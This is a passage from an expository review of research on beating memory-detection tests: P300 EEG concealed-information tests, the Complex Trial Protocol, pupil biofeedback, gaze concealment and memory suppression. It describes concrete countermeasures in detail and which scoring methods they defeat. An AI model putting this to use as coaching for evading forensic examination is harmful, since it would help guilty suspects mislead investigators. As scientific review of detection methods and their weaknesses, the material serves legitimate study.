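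Even a successful replication would have left a gap in the argument. Curare blocks movement, but the brain can still send the command to move, and that command can speed up the heart by itself. A paralysed rat might therefore have learned to try to struggle. The ventilator also affects heart rate by changing the levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood, so its settings could have altered how far the heart rate was able to rise or fall.

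### What people learned to do with their heart rate

People can learn to change their heart rate while watching it on a display. In experiments from the 1970s onward, volunteers usually managed larger increases than decreases, and the decreases were often only a few beats per minute. It is hard to show that any of this control is direct, because heart rate changes with each breath and rises when a person tenses almost any large muscle.

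Researchers can check whether people are changing their heart rate indirectly, through breathing or muscle tension, but each check can miss something. People asked to breathe in time with a signal may still change how deeply they breathe. Recording muscle activity in the arm can miss tension in the thighs. Researchers can also subtract the heart-rate change predicted from breathing and movement, but their equation may not capture all of breathing's effect. The difference between direct and indirect control matters to an examiner, who may be able to detect an indirect method with a breathing belt or a muscle sensor.

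Asking people to hide an emotion has modest effects on heart rate and skin conductance. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis of experiments with healthy adults, found that the results depended on what researchers told the comparison group. Instructions to suppress an emotion lowered heart rate by 0.32 standard deviations compared with instructions to respond naturally. Compared with no instructions, they raised skin conductance by 0.19 standard deviations, which would work against someone trying to appear calm.

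### Learning to change the pupil

Pupil size is a good test of training because people can't normally feel it change. Few researchers had tried to train it before 2023, and they had mixed success. In *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback* (2023), Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues randomly assigned 56 people to real or false feedback. Everyone learned the same mental strategies beforehand. To widen their pupils, they could imagine a frightening or joyful situation, and to narrow them, they could imagine a safe one while concentrating on their body and breathing. On each of three days, they made 30 attempts to widen their pupils and 30 to narrow them, each lasting 15 seconds.

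The trained group watched a circle that grew and shrank with their pupils, on a display designed to keep brightness constant. The control group saw a circle that followed the pupils of someone in the trained group, so they had the same strategies, practice and images, but no information about their own pupils. The researchers measured pupil control as the difference in pupil size between widening and narrowing attempts. The trained group did clearly better, with a partial eta squared of 0.50, meaning the group difference accounted for about half of the variation left after the other factors in the analysis. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 0.67, so the true effect could be much smaller or somewhat larger.

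The trained group kept their advantage when the circle stopped giving feedback at the end of the third day. They also did better than a second control group, who believed that their false feedback was real, so it is unlikely that the trained group did better merely because they felt more motivated or successful. A weakness of the study is that the experimenter knew who was in which group, although participants sat apart in a shielded room and software processed the data automatically.

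Meissner and colleagues then trained another 25 people and tested them before and after. Before receiving any feedback, these participants had some control over their pupil size using the strategies alone, and training improved it. People in the first experiment could widen their pupils well from the first session but took longer to learn to narrow them.

The researchers also recorded heart activity in a subgroup. These people's hearts beat faster when they tried to widen their pupils than when they tried to narrow them, and this difference grew over the sessions. After training, but not before, people with better pupil control had larger heart-rate differences, with a correlation of 0.63. They had probably learned to raise and lower their general arousal, unlike D.W., the student whose pupil control did not appear to depend on arousal.

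Twenty trainees could widen or narrow their pupils while pressing a button whenever they heard a target sound, a task they did with over 95 percent accuracy. This task was easier to combine with imagery than the button task in the sexual-arousal experiments, which required people to follow the meaning of a story. Target sounds produced larger pupil responses when the trainees were keeping their pupils small than when they were keeping them wide. A person might therefore be able to change their reaction to an event by shifting their arousal beforehand, but Meissner and colleagues did not try this in a recognition test.

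People trained to change their pupil size may not feel different when they do so, which could mislead anyone using their pupils to judge their feelings. In a follow-up, *Pupil-based arousal self-regulation*, trained participants widened or narrowed their pupils while hearing unpleasant or neutral sounds. This had no immediate effect on how they rated their feelings, but those who had improved most at narrowing their pupils reported milder feelings, particularly after unpleasant sounds.

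### Hiding recognition in eye movements

People can choose where to look, so a recognition test based on gaze should be easier to cheat than one based on the pupil. In *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces*, Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues (2023) used a version of the test that makes cheating harder by giving people another task for their eyes. Participants had five seconds to memorise four faces, one of which was famous in half of the trials. They then saw a single face and had to report whether it had been among the four.

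When a familiar face appears among unknown ones, people typically look towards it during the first second and then avoid it, probably because the unknown faces take more effort to memorise. Delmas and colleagues measured this by subtracting the share of time spent on the average unknown face from the share spent on the famous one. In their first experiment, the difference averaged +0.06 early in the trial and −0.06 later. If people looked only at the faces, the later figure would mean they spent about 20.5 percent of the time on the famous face and 26.5 percent on each unknown one.

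That experiment had three groups of 15 people. One group just did the memory task, another also tried to hide which faces they knew, and the third did the same after being advised to look equally at all four faces. All three groups showed the same pattern.

In the second experiment, Delmas and colleagues showed two new groups of 15 a three-minute slideshow that explained the pattern and included a graph of it from earlier research. Halfway through the 64 trials, one group saw that graph again, while the other saw a graph of their own eye movements. In the remaining trials, the pattern disappeared only in the group that had seen their own data. That group's early and late scores then differed by only 0.002. Memory performance did not differ reliably between the groups, so an examiner could not use it to spot people trying to cheat.

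Equalising average viewing time did not stop a classifier from identifying which faces these participants knew. The classifier combined four measures: early viewing time, later viewing time, the number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on a spot), and the number of separate visits to a face. When Delmas and colleagues trained it on other participants, it separated famous from unknown faces almost perfectly in the feedback group, scoring about 1.00 on an index where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.82 for the group advised only to look at the faces equally.

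The near-perfect score warrants some caution because the classifier also scored 0.82 in the feedback group when the researchers gave it randomly assigned labels, which should have produced a score close to 0.5. Its balanced accuracy, another measure, was 1.00 with real labels and 0.59 with random ones, so it did appear to pick up recognition. But the experiment had no innocent participants. The researchers represented them with trials that showed no famous face, taken from the same people who knew the famous faces.

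In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) tested 20 participants who had stolen examination questions in a mock crime and 19 innocent participants. The researchers asked the guilty participants to hide what they knew but gave them no techniques for doing so. An eye-movement test classified 94.9 percent of participants correctly, while a polygraph examiner classified 88.2 percent correctly, excluding five inconclusive recordings. Improvised concealment didn't defeat either test, but the researchers did not test how well people could hide their knowledge after individual feedback.

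### Why feedback worked when instructions did not

The people who saw the earlier graph twice knew what pattern to avoid, but not whether they were producing it. Looking at one face for 20.5 percent of the time instead of 25 percent is hard to notice while trying to memorise three others. The feedback group could correct themselves because they saw from a graph of their own gaze whether they were avoiding the famous face too much or not enough. Seeing that their earlier attempts had failed may also have motivated them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

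People often misjudge how well they are faking. In the experiment by Adams and colleagues, heterosexual men reported that they had increased their response to homosexual material, but the measurements showed no significant increase. People who wrongly believe that a method is working have no reason to try another. People training to control their pupil size had a similar problem, since they could imagine a frightening scene but could not feel how far their pupils had widened. Real feedback let them compare strategies and keep the ones that worked.

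More precise instructions can sometimes replace feedback. For example, telling people to look at each item in turn for the same time gives them a method for looking equally at everything, not just the goal. Delmas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this instruction reduced the difference in gaze between familiar and unfamiliar items, although a classifier still detected familiarity well.

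Feedback does not always work either. Quinsey and Chaplin reported that few of the rapists and child molesters they treated learned to control their sexual responses to pictures with biofeedback alone. For feedback to work, the trainee must have a method that affects the signal, and the display must show the measure the examiner will use. In the famous-faces experiment, participants saw how long they had looked at each kind of face and learned to equalise those times. They never saw the classifier's score, so nobody knows whether they could have learned to lower it too.

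## Can people beat an EEG recognition test by adding responses?

People in the famous-faces experiment had five seconds to correct where they looked, but a P300 is usually over within a second. David Lykken, who invented the CIT, expected this speed to protect an EEG version of the test. He wrote in 1998 that countermeasures were unlikely to work because nobody had shown that people could change these brain responses at will. In 2004, Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues showed in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* that people could beat the original EEG test by making small secret responses to the irrelevant items. A redesigned test resists this method much better, though mainly when the examiner already knows which item is the probe.

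### How the three-stimulus test works

The original EEG test shows three kinds of item: the probe, the irrelevants and a *target*. The target is unrelated to the crime, but the examiner picks it in advance and assigns it a separate button. Suppose someone has stolen a ring. Words such as "ring", "watch" and "bracelet" appear on a screen in random order, one every three seconds. If "bracelet" is the target, the person presses "yes" for "bracelet" and "no" for everything else, so a thief presses "no" for "ring" and falsely denies recognising it. In the 2004 experiments, a sixth of the items were probes, a sixth were targets and the rest were irrelevants.

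The target keeps people's attention on the screen. They can't tell which word is coming next, so they have to read each one to avoid missing the target. Examiners discard the results of anyone who misses too many targets. Because the target is rare and meaningful to everyone, it also shows what a person's P300 looks like, whereas the probe is meaningful only to a guilty person.

The examiner then has to decide whether one person's response to the probe is reliably larger than their response to the irrelevants. Averaging leaves only one probe average and one irrelevant average to compare, and these will differ a little by chance. A statistical method called the *bootstrap* estimates how much the difference might vary if the examiner could repeat the whole test. With 30 recordings of responses to the probe, it works like this:

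1. A computer draws 30 of these recordings at random, returning each one to the pool before drawing the next, so some come up several times and others not at all.
2. It averages the recordings it has drawn and measures the P300 in the average.
3. It does the same with the irrelevant recordings and subtracts their P300 from the probe's.
4. It repeats these steps 100 times, which gives 100 differences.

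If at least 90 of the differences are positive, the examiner classifies the person as knowing the probe. For innocent people, about half should be positive on average, but individuals vary, and about one in ten would reach 90 by chance.

The 2004 experiments used a near-equivalent of this rule, in which the mean of the differences had to be more than 1.29 times their standard deviation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guilty person's mean difference is 3 microvolts and the standard deviation is 2. The ratio is

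3 / 2 = 1.5,

so the examiner classifies them as knowing the probe. If a countermeasure cuts the mean to 2 microvolts and leaves the standard deviation alone, the ratio falls to 1 and the person passes, even though about 84 percent of the differences are still positive. Examiners using this rule normally count anyone who falls short of the cutoff as innocent, whereas the CQT has an inconclusive range. A guilty person therefore doesn't have to make an irrelevant item look like the crime detail. They only have to make the difference uncertain.

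### Secret responses to the irrelevants

The idea for a countermeasure came from the target word, an ordinary word that produces a P300 because the examiner has attached a task to it. A guilty person should be able to do the same in secret with other ordinary words.

In their first experiment, Rosenfeld and colleagues divided 33 psychology students into one innocent group and two guilty groups of 11 each. The guilty students committed a mock crime, such as taking a ring from a desk drawer. The test had six probes, including the stolen item, the colour of the paper lining the drawer and the name of the ring's owner. One guilty group learned a different secret act for the irrelevants in each of five categories. They pressed the left forefinger or middle finger against their leg, wiggled the left or right big toe, or imagined the experimenter slapping them. They did nothing for the irrelevants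 in the sixth category, which therefore stood out from the others.

The test detected 9 of the 11 guilty students who used no countermeasures but only 2 of the 11 who used them. It also wrongly classified one of the 11 innocent students as guilty. A second scoring method checks whether the response to the probe looks more like the response to the target than like the response to the irrelevants. It detected only 6 of 11 guilty students, with or without countermeasures.

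The second experiment tested advanced students on their own birth dates once a week for three weeks. In the first week, they knew nothing about countermeasures, and the test detected 12 of 13. In the second, they secretly responded to three of the four irrelevant dates, and detection fell to 6 of 12. In the third, the researchers told them to stop, but the test still detected only 7 of 12.

Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the third-week results, because the test detected 9 of 10 people in a control group in both the first and third weeks. The trained students had also returned to their original reaction times, so they seem to have stopped adding responses. At least five of the 12 looked innocent, with a large response to the target and small responses to both the probe and the irrelevants. Rosenfeld and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 7 of 13 people in a pilot study, but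 could not explain it. The evidence comes from two small groups in one laboratory, but if the effect is robust, a guilty person could practise beforehand and then take the test without doing anything an examiner might catch.

In the birth-date experiment, the response to the probe fell a lot and the responses to the irrelevants rose only slightly, although nobody had told the students to suppress their response to the probe. In the earlier arithmetic example, by contrast, the probe response stayed at 10 microvolts and the irrelevant responses rose to match it. The probe response probably fell in the experiment because the probe stands out less once several other items have tasks attached to them.

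Attaching the secret acts to particular items seems to matter. Counting backward by sevens during the comparison questions helped trained people beat the polygraph, but Sasaki and colleagues, and Rosenfeld's group in a pilot study, found it largely ineffective against the P300 test. Someone who counts continuously through an EEG test is equally distracted during the probe and the irrelevants, so counting probably has little effect on the difference between the brain's responses to them.

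### Separating the two decisions

Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues (2008), in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*, attributed the older test's weakness to its target task. People have to decide whether each word is the target, and a guilty person also has to recognise the probe at the same time. Earlier research had found that a second, unrelated task draws attention away from the first and shrinks the P300, so the researchers moved the target decision about a second later.

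Each trial in the Complex Trial Protocol begins with a white word, either the probe or an irrelevant, which stays on the screen for 300 milliseconds. The person presses the same "I saw it" button for either. After a dark interval of 1.1 to 1.55 seconds, the word comes back in colour, and the person presses one button if it is green and another if it is any other colour. The examiner scores only the brain's response to the white word. Every 20 to 30 trials, the examiner stops the test and asks which word just appeared. Anyone who gets this wrong more than once fails, which discourages people from blurring their vision. Because the white word requires no choice, a guilty person should have more attention free to notice the probe. The researchers expected this to make the P300 to the probe larger than the P300s to the irrelevants, even after a countermeasure had raised the latter.

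In the first experiment, 12 students took the test in three successive weeks. The probe was their mother's first name, their surname or their home town. In the second week, the researchers tried to help the students beat the test. The students learned the irrelevant words three to five days in advance, memorised a secret act for each one and knew why the method was supposed to work. A second experiment tested 12 members of the public in Chicago, who learned their secret acts just before the test.

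The results are shown below with those of the older test. The examiner can compare the response to the probe with the average response to all the irrelevants or, more strictly, with the largest response to any one irrelevant.

| Test | Week 1, no countermeasures | Week 2, countermeasures | Week 3, no countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stimulus test, against the average | 12 of 13 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
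| Complex Trial Protocol, students, against the average | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Complex Trial Protocol, students, against the largest | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Complex Trial Protocol, public, against the average | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 10 |
| Complex Trial Protocol, public, against the largest | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 7 of 10 |

Rosenfeld later gave the students' second-week result as 10 of 11. The original report gives 10 of 12, or 11 of 12 if the researchers measured one man's unusually timed P300 in a window chosen for him. Choosing a window to suit one person makes the evidence weak, so 10 of 12 is the safer figure. In an innocent group of 12, comparing the probe response with the average irrelevant response produced one false alarm, and comparing it with the largest produced none.

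Countermeasures raised the response to the irrelevants, as intended, but they also raised the response to the probe, from an average of 11.3 microvolts in the first week to 13.8 in the second across both experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the countermeasure itself caused this, because people have to check whether each word is an irrelevant or the probe to know when to make the secret response, and checking draws more attention to the probe. The same should be true in the older test, but there people must also decide at the same time whether the word is a target, which may take away more attention than the checking adds.

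The 2008 design had a possible flaw. Half of the probes later turned green, but only about one in nine irrelevants did, so a guilty person might have learned that the probe predicted a target. The low false-alarm rate is evidence against a simple version of this problem, but innocent people were less likely to notice the connection because the probe meant nothing to them. In 2009, Rosenfeld's group compared equal and unequal chances of a target. The test detected 10 of 12 people when the chances were equal and all 12 when they were unequal, so it can work without the imbalance.

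Later experiments mostly supported the new test. In Winograd and Rosenfeld's mock-crime experiment, as described by Rosenfeld, it detected 10 of 12 guilty people without countermeasures and all 12 with them, and it wrongly flagged one of 12 innocent people. *The P300-Based, Complex Trial Protocol for Concealed Information Detection* (Labkovsky and Rosenfeld, 2011) examined whether people would evade detection better by responding to fewer items. Five groups of 12 students silently thought of a name when they saw one, two, three or all four of the irrelevant dates, or all four and their own birthday. The test detected 11 or 12 people in each group.

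In a 2012 experiment by Hu and colleagues with eight irrelevant items, the detection rate fell as people secretly responded to more of them. It was 100 percent with no secret responses, 92 percent when people responded to two items, 83 percent with four and 71 percent with six. Each group had only 12 to 14 people, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the steady decline suggests that people may be able to make the test less effective by responding to more items.

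Most of these experiments came from Rosenfeld's laboratory. Funicelli and colleagues published an independent validation in 2021, using personal information as the probe and comparing groups of 12 people. Guilty and innocent people differed by 1.65 standard deviations without the countermeasure and 1.15 with it, according to *Decoding deception with the P300*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner. The countermeasure may have weakened the signal, but the groups were too small to be sure.

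### Can reaction times give people away?

A person who has to remember which item needs which secret act tends to press the button late. In the 2004 birth-date experiment, reaction times to the irrelevant items more than doubled for most students during the countermeasure week, and the slowest press times of the first week were still faster than the fastest of the second. In the mock-crime experiment, countermeasure users were also slower on average, but at least five were as fast as guilty students who used no countermeasures, and all five beat the test. The two slowest failed to beat it. The people who beat the test may therefore be the ones whose reaction times look least suspicious.

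Reaction times worked better in the Complex Trial Protocol, because the "I saw it" button normally requires no decision. Every participant in the 2008 experiments was significantly slower in the countermeasure week than in the first week. The student who beat the test with a countermeasure slowed by an average of 59 milliseconds, which the researchers could detect because they had hundreds of her earlier responses for comparison. An examiner who meets a suspect for the first time has no such baseline, but could compare reaction times within the test. People using no countermeasures tended to press more slowly for the probe, while those using them tended to be slower for the irrelevants.

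Labkovsky and Rosenfeld identified 41 of their 60 countermeasure users from reaction times. They also looked for a second sign, the *P900*, a positive brain response at the front and top of the head about 900 milliseconds after an item. It appeared after the probe when people countered two or three of the four irrelevants. The researchers think it may occur when a person realises that an item needs no secret response. It didn't appear in the groups that countered one irrelevant, all four, or every item, so a guilty person could avoid it by countering a different number of items.

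People can also hide the slowing. In a follow-up to the 2004 experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that students could easily slow all their responses until the differences in reaction time between items disappeared. An examiner who knew a person's normal speed would find the overall pace suspicious. In a 2011 study of the Complex Trial Protocol, Sokolovsky and colleagues had participants make the secret mental response and the button press together instead of one after the other. Reaction time then stopped being a reliable sign of countermeasures, but the test still detected most of the participants from their P300.

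A guilty person therefore has two separate tasks, beating the recognition test and hiding the slowing. A slow or irregular response may show that someone is doing something extra, but it doesn't show that they recognise the probe. Innocent people often tried countermeasures in the polygraph experiments, but when the 2004 paper appeared, nobody had studied how often they do so in a CIT.

### When the examiner does not know the probe

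Investigators trying to prevent an attack may have only a list of possible target cities and hope to identify the right one from a suspect's brain responses. In a 2011 experiment by Meixner and Rosenfeld, participants took the Complex Trial Protocol, some after planning a mock attack. Using the details of the plan, the researchers detected all 12 planners. They then analyzed the responses without those details, treating the item with the largest P300 as the presumed probe and comparing it with the item with the next largest. This identified 10 of the 12 planners, with no false alarms among innocent participants.

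Lukács, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol*, saw that this comparison had a weakness. The examiner looks at only one irrelevant, so a guilty person needs to make only one irrelevant stand out. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the probe produces 10 microvolts, two countered irrelevants produce 10 and 9, and four others produce 4 each. The irrelevants average

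(10 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 6 ≈ 5.8 microvolts,

which leaves the probe 4.2 microvolts ahead of the average. But it is no larger than the largest irrelevant, so an examiner making the stricter comparison finds no difference at all.

The researchers also tried to make the countermeasure easier. They suspected that the Complex Trial Protocol resists countermeasures partly because people struggle to remember a separate secret act for each item during a demanding test. So they had participants choose just two neutral words, such as "dog" and "cat". Participants silently said one word whenever either of two chosen irrelevants appeared and the other word for everything else, including the probe. This set the two chosen irrelevants apart and grouped the probe with the remaining items.

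The experiment tested 60 people using surnames and offered a small cafeteria voucher for beating the test. One group used the new countermeasure, another used the older kind on two irrelevants, a third was guilty but used no countermeasures, and a fourth was innocent. Comparing the probe with the average of all the irrelevants still worked well in both countermeasure groups, but comparing it with the largest irrelevant was severely vulnerable to countermeasures.

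When the examiner knows the probe, they can respond to the countermeasure by comparing the probe response with the average response to the irrelevants. This protects innocent people less, because a probe can exceed the average even if one of the irrelevants produced a larger response. The average is much less useful when the examiner doesn't know the probe. Comparing the largest of several responses with the average of the rest favours a positive result whether or not the person knows anything, and Rosenfeld reports that this produced too many false alarms in the mock-attack experiment. The countermeasure therefore defeats the version of the test that investigators would most need to prevent an attack.

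Rosenfeld replied that the two-word method is difficult and needs a lot of practice. In 2022, Olson and colleagues studied the effects of practising a countermeasure, using both personal information and details of a mock crime. For participants who had not practised, Knappe and colleagues list a score of 0.88 for personal information and 0.65 for crime details, where 0.5 is chance. The score for crime details is poor, but in recent Complex Trial experiments with mock crimes and no countermeasures, scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.94. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the poor detection was due to the countermeasure and how much to weak memories of the crime.

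### What the meta-analysis adds

Knappe and colleagues combined 54 results from P300 tests, counting separate experimental conditions from the same paper as separate studies. Guilty and innocent people differed by an average of 1.59 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.38 to 1.80), a large effect but smaller than the 1.89 in a 2014 meta-analysis. Results varied so much that the researchers estimated a new study could find a difference anywhere from 0.31, which would make the test barely useful, to 2.87, which would make it excellent.

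When Knappe and colleagues considered the kind of test and the kind of information together, countermeasures reduced the effect by 1.05 in the older test, and the newer Complex Trial Protocol almost exactly offset this loss. Across both tests, the average effect was 1.35 with countermeasures and 1.67 without them. This difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison combines the older test, which countermeasures weaken, with the newer one, which resists them.

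Their model gives an idea of the size of these effects. For a three-stimulus test about a mock crime, it predicts a difference of 1.30 standard deviations without countermeasures and

1.30 − 1.05 = 0.25

with them. For the Complex Trial Protocol, the corresponding predictions are 1.24 and 1.30. The protocol made little difference to mock-crime tests when nobody used countermeasures, so its main advantage there is its resistance to them.

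Only two of the 54 results behind these predictions involved countermeasures in a Complex Trial test about a mock crime. The effect was 2.80 in Winograd and Rosenfeld's experiment and 0.53 in the unpractised group of the experiment by Olson and colleagues. The predicted 1.30 is not close to either. For the older test, the four mock-crime results with countermeasures came from just two papers, the 2004 one and a virtual-reality experiment by Mertens and Allen. The virtual-reality experiment detected only 47 percent of guilty people even without countermeasures, and between 11 and 27 percent with them. Knappe and colleagues also list the first condition of the 2004 mock-crime experiment as a Complex Trial test, although it used the three-stimulus test.

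The meta-analysis left out experiments that included practice sessions or gave participants feedback on their performance. This makes the remaining results easier to compare, but practice and feedback might help a determined person improve. People who controlled their pupils or equalised their gaze did much better once they could see their own results. The pooled figures therefore measure how well the test works against people who learned a countermeasure shortly beforehand, not against someone who had trained for weeks using an EEG recording.

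Almost all the participants were healthy young adults in laboratories. In 2004, Rosenfeld and colleagues knew of only one published field study of a P300 test, and the test's accuracy in that study was about chance. According to Rosenfeld, laboratory attempts to raise participants' motivation have changed their behaviour but not the P300. This is some evidence that higher stakes alone won't spoil the test, though they might make a suspect practise harder.

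### Showing items too quickly for a secret response

A secret response takes time because the person has to read the word, remember whether it needs a response, and then make one. Some researchers have tried to remove this time by showing words in the same place, several per second, so that people fail to notice most of them. A word that matters to the viewer, such as their own name, can still reach awareness and produce a P300. A guilty person has little opportunity to respond to the irrelevants because most of them go unnoticed.

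Bowman and colleagues tested this in *Countering Countermeasures* (2014). Participants lied about their own first name while watching a rapid stream of names, and the researchers instructed them to use several countermeasures. The method still detected the deception with every one. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and a person's own name is about the easiest word to notice in a fast stream. Rosenfeld's group found that the older P300 tests detect details of a mock crime less readily than personal information. A suspect who saw the colour of a drawer lining once, months ago, might not notice the word for that colour when several words appear each second.

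Rapid presentation also doesn't prevent someone from preparing. People can pick out a word from a rapid stream if they know what to look for, which is how they spot a target. If a guilty person learns one of the irrelevants in advance, they could search for it and perhaps make it produce a P300. The examiner can make this harder by keeping the irrelevants secret and changing them often. A person might also notice an irrelevant during the test if it repeats, and then start looking for it.

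*Masking* goes further by showing another image immediately after the word, so that the person doesn't consciously see the word. Maoz, Breska and Ben-Shakhar used this method in 2012 with skin conductance instead of EEG, and found that masked personal details still produced larger responses than neutral items. Masking is less suited to measuring the P300, which is usually small or absent when people don't consciously see an item.

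Maoz and colleagues tested whether unseen items could produce a response, not whether people could beat the test. Someone who can't see the items can't choose which ones to counter, but they can still imagine something exciting at random moments. This would add responses to probes and irrelevants alike. The average difference between the two might stay the same, but the responses would vary more from trial to trial, so a small difference could be too uncertain to count as recognition.

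## Can people hold back the brain's response to something they recognise?

A guilty person who secretly wiggles a toe for "watch" and "bracelet" still recognises "ring", and their brain still responds to it. To pass without adding any responses, they would have to prevent their brain from responding when they read "ring". Experiments published in 2013 and 2015 suggested that people can do this, at least partly. Most later attempts failed, including one supervised by the lead researcher of the 2013 work.

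Lowering the response to the probe would show much more control than raising the responses to other items, because the person would have to change their reaction to something they recognise. This matters because part of the forensic appeal of memory detection, according to Murphy and Rissman's *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020), is an assumption that some brain activity is less under conscious control than speech, skin conductance or even eye movements. If people can suppress the P300 to a probe, this assumption is wrong for the signal that most EEG memory tests use.

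Suppression would also be harder for an examiner to counter. Averaging the responses to the irrelevant items doesn't help if the response to the probe no longer stands out, and there would be no secret acts to slow the button presses.

However, a smaller response to the probe doesn't prove suppression. Someone could also reduce the response by blurring their vision, and in the 2004 birth-date experiment it fell when other dates were paired with secret acts. Researchers therefore have to check that people kept reading the words and that their responses to the other items stayed the same.

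### The think/no-think method

The idea of suppressing a P300 came from *think/no-think*, a method that memory researchers introduced in 2001. Satish, Hellerstedt and colleagues (2022) describe the usual procedure in *EEG evidence that morally relevant autobiographical memories can be suppressed*. People first learn pairs of loosely related words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then see the first word of each pair many times. If the word is green, they recall its partner. If it is red, they attend to it but try to stop its partner from coming to mind. In a surprise test afterwards, they typically remember the suppressed partners less well than partners they had neither suppressed nor practised.

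In EEG recordings, recalling the partner produces a positive wave over the parietal part of the scalp, towards the back of the head, usually about 500 to 800 milliseconds after the cue. The wave is smaller when people suppress the memory. Researchers interpret it as a sign of *recollection*, which means remembering the details of an event and not just finding something familiar. It resembles the P300 in timing and position, and the two are hard to separate in a recording.

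Suppressing a memory is harder in a recognition test such as the CIT, though, because the word on the screen names the thing the person is trying not to remember. In think/no-think, "roach" never appears while the person is trying to keep it out of mind.

### Suppressing an imagined burglary

Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests*, combined think/no-think with the three-stimulus test. They ran two experiments with 24 people each, one in Germany and one in England. Participants imagined being a burglar and searched pictures of rooms on a computer until they found 24 objects, such as a gold watch. They spent at least 16 seconds on each room, judging what the object was worth and whether they wanted to steal it. A separate group of ten people recognised the names of the objects with 98 percent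 accuracy and said the memories came to mind almost automatically.

Each participant then took the EEG test in three blocks, with different words in each:

- In the cooperative block, they tried to remember as many details as possible about any object they recognised.
- In the uncooperative block, they tried to stop any memory of the burglary from coming to mind, without distracting themselves.
- In the innocent block, none of the words referred to objects they had found.

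The researchers told participants to read every word and pay full attention to it in all three blocks.

The first experiment used equal numbers of probes, targets and irrelevants. The probes produced a larger P300 than the irrelevants, by 0.48 standard deviations when participants cooperated and 0.03 when they suppressed. When they suppressed, their response to the probes was indistinguishable from that in the innocent block. In the second experiment, only a sixth of the items were probes, as is usual in these tests. The difference was 1.03 standard deviations when participants cooperated and 0.48 when they suppressed, so suppression reduced the response to rare probes but did not remove it.

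Responses to the targets and irrelevants did not change reliably between blocks, which makes it unlikely that participants had stopped paying attention. Participants found that suppression took much more effort than recall. Afterwards they remembered fewer of the suppressed objects than of those they had deliberately recalled, but suppression had not erased the memories, since they remembered the suppressed objects at least as well as objects that had not come up in the EEG test.

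Averaged across both experiments and several ways of scoring the test, 22 percent more participants counted as guilty when they cooperated than when they suppressed their memories. The second experiment is closer to a real test. One of its analyses used the P300's height with a strict cutoff and included only people with a clear response to the targets. It classified 16 of 21 people as guilty when they cooperated, 9 of 23 when they suppressed their memories and 3 of 21 in the innocent block. Many people who suppressed their memories passed, but as a group they still looked guiltier than they did in the innocent block.

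The first experiment is less useful for judging individuals, because about half of the participants showed no reliable P300 even to the targets, and the test performed poorly even when participants cooperated. Each item appeared equally often, so none was rare enough to produce a large response.

Even occasional suppression would matter if investigators used the test to clear suspects. Bergström and colleagues point out that supporters of P300 tests have credited the tests with helping to free people in real cases. If suppression works, a missing response shows only that the person wasn't remembering the crime at that moment, and they might still have the memory.

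### Suppressing a real theft

Hu, Bergström and colleagues (2015), in *Suppressing Unwanted Autobiographical Memories Reduces Their Automatic Influences*, used a more realistic crime and the Complex Trial Protocol, the redesigned test that resists added responses. They randomly assigned people to three groups and analysed 26 from each. Two groups stole a ring from a faculty member's mailbox. The instructions never mentioned a ring, so the thieves knew about it only from taking it. One of these groups tried to keep the theft from coming to mind throughout the test, without thinking of something else instead. The other received no instructions about their memories. The third group wrote their initials on a poster and knew nothing about a theft. Everyone expected to receive 10 dollars if they appeared innocent.

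The researchers measured the P300 in two ways. The *baseline-to-peak* measure is the height of the P300 above the voltage just before the word appeared. The *peak-to-peak* measure is the drop from the top of the P300 to the lowest point of the negative wave that follows it. The table shows, in microvolts, how much larger each response was for the probe than for the irrelevants. The figures in brackets show how well the measure separated each guilty group from the innocent group, where 0.5 again means chance.

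| Measure | Guilty, no memory instructions | Guilty, suppressing | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P300, baseline-to-peak | 1.76 (0.84) | 0.38 (0.57) | −0.09 |
| Late negative wave | 0.84 (0.60) | 1.59 (0.76) | 0.32 |
| P300, peak-to-peak | 2.60 (0.80) | 1.97 (0.73) | 0.24 |

Suppression hid the theft on the first measure. It barely helped on the third, because the people who suppressed the memory had a smaller P300 but a deeper negative wave after it. Hu and colleagues suggest that this wave reflects the brain monitoring a conflict between automatic recognition and the attempt to suppress it, which would mean that the attempt to hide the memory revealed it.

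The baseline-to-peak measure might still detect suppressed memories moderately well, because the 95 percent confidence interval for its score of 0.57 ran from 0.42 to 0.73. The result therefore doesn't prove that the suppressing and innocent groups were the same.

Participants then took an *autobiographical implicit association test*, which uses reaction times to find out which of two events a person treats as true. They sorted sentences by pressing one of two keys. In some blocks, sentences about taking the ring shared a key with obviously true sentences, such as "I am in front of a computer". In others, they shared a key with obviously false ones. A thief should be faster when sentences about the theft share a key with true sentences, and an innocent person should be faster when they share a key with false ones. The difference in speed is converted into a score, which is positive for guilt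 and negative for innocence.

The average score was 0.47 in the guilty group without memory instructions, 0.13 in the suppressing group and −0.45 in the innocent group. Earlier suppression had therefore weakened the automatic association between the theft and the truth, although the researchers had not told anyone to suppress during this second test. The suppressing group still scored well above the innocent group, and the confidence intervals for their averages did not overlap. But the suppressing group's average was close to zero, so many of them would also have been hard to classify with this test.

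### Rosenfeld's objections

Rosenfeld was a co-author of the 2015 paper, but by 2019 he doubted that either study had shown suppression of the P300.

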